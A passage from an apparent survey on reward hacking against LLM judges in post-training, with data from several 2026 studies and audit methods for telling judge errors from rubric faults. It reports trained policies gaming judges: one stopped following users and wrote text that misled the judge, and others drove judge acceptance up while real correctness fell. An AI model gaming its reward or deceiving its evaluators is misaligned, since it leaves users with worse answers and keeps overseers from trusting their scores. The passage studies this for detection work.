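A judge may be highly consistent, as the GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm was, and still be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on whether medical answers met individual criteria. GPT-5 agreed with the vote on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 61.9%. The Qwen model wrongly gave credit on 37.1% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 1.0%. Random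 errors would have gone in both directions, so running this judge several times would not remove most of the error.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced each error in turn in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a 120-billion-parameter gold judge to score answers, trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. On held-out answers, a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when policies were trained against the immediate judge, its scores for them rose while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. This is generalisation error, because r̂ was high and h was low.

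Policies trained against the reasoning judge also earned high scores from the gold judge. When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge. Here r̂ and h were both high and r* was low, which is systematic label error, and the gold score alone would not have revealed it. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on a public creative-writing benchmark, where it preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

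### When a judge scores the outputs directly

If the judge scores the policy's outputs during training, no separate reward model has to generalise from the judge's labels to new outputs. One can still distinguish two kinds of error by defining h as the verdict of a careful reader who applies the same written standard as the judge. The difference r̂ − h is then the judge's error in applying the standard, and h − r* is the error in the standard itself. The first corresponds to generalisation error, because it can be small on ordinary outputs and large on those that optimisation favours. Defining h as the judge's average verdict would be less informative, because r̂ and h would then differ only by random variation and every systematic error would count as label error.

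Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, isolated the judge's failure by asking only whether an answer to a school mathematics problem was correct, so the standard itself had no fault. The judges saw no reference answer. For a policy with half a billion parameters, the results over 150 training steps were:

| Judge (Qwen2.5) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
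|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded the same policy for actual correctness, it ended at 32%, so the judge caused the fall to 9%. The largest judge may not be the reason the policy failed to improve under it, because a correct reward didn't clearly help this small policy either. A policy three times the size gained about 5 points from a correct reward but no detectable amount from any judge.

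Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). But *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's initial accuracy did not predict which flaws policies exploited (0.379, where 0.5 is guessing). Multiplying the policy's tendency to produce a flaw by the judge's rate of accepting it did predict this (0.974).

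### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete ones

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both differences in one system. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, using the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the policy's newly earned credits on rubric criteria were rejected by all three frontier models.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
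|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Every judge used the same rubric, so these rejected credits are failures to apply it. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. For example, both gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. A policy that exploits one judge may therefore also earn some undeserved credit from another.

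The stronger judge did not protect the policy from faults in the rubric. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to verified correctness or things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this weighting as a plausible but unproven cause, since they did not retrain with different weights.

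*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in clinical consultations. Training raised rubric coverage by 5 points but lowered the answers' appropriateness, which the reward left out, by 28. Without the rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all. A judge from the same model family as the training reward found a smaller loss, which suggests that related judges share some biases.

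### Which parts of the split carry over, and which tests change?

| Set-up | Random label error | Generalisation error or its counterpart | Systematic label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human comparisons | Labellers' slips | Probability moved wrongly to or from uncompared outputs | Mistakes that labellers share |
| Judge's verdicts train a reward model | Variation between repeated verdicts | Reward model's errors in extending the verdicts | Judge's consistent mistakes and faults in its rubric |
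| Judge scores outputs directly | Variation between repeated verdicts | Judge's consistent failures to apply the rubric | Faults in the rubric |

The audit and the relabelling of current outputs both still work for DPO. For the audit, developers can pair the trained policy's outputs with the starting policy's and ask ordinary labellers and experts to judge the pairs, using the implicit reward as the model's score. Held-out accuracy is even less useful than before, since Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the quality of the policy's summaries.

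A judge that scores outputs directly has no preference dataset of its own to enlarge, so developers can't use learning curves or the retraining test. They can instead replace the judge and the rubric one at a time. If a better judge with the same rubric fixes the policy, the old judge was misapplying the rubric. If a better rubric with the same judge fixes it, the old rubric was probably at fault, although the new one may also be easier for the judge to apply.

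The audit becomes a comparison between judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their grades shows the training judge's own failures, but not faults in the rubric or problems that both judges miss, like the one Liu and colleagues found by reading the outputs.

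Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without it. In all four runs, this measure rose and fell with the frontier models' rubric score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). When the weak judge was used for training, the measure stopped improving partway through, while that judge's own score kept climbing. Because the measure uses the rubric as its standard, it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out, so developers still need experts who judge the answers without the rubric.
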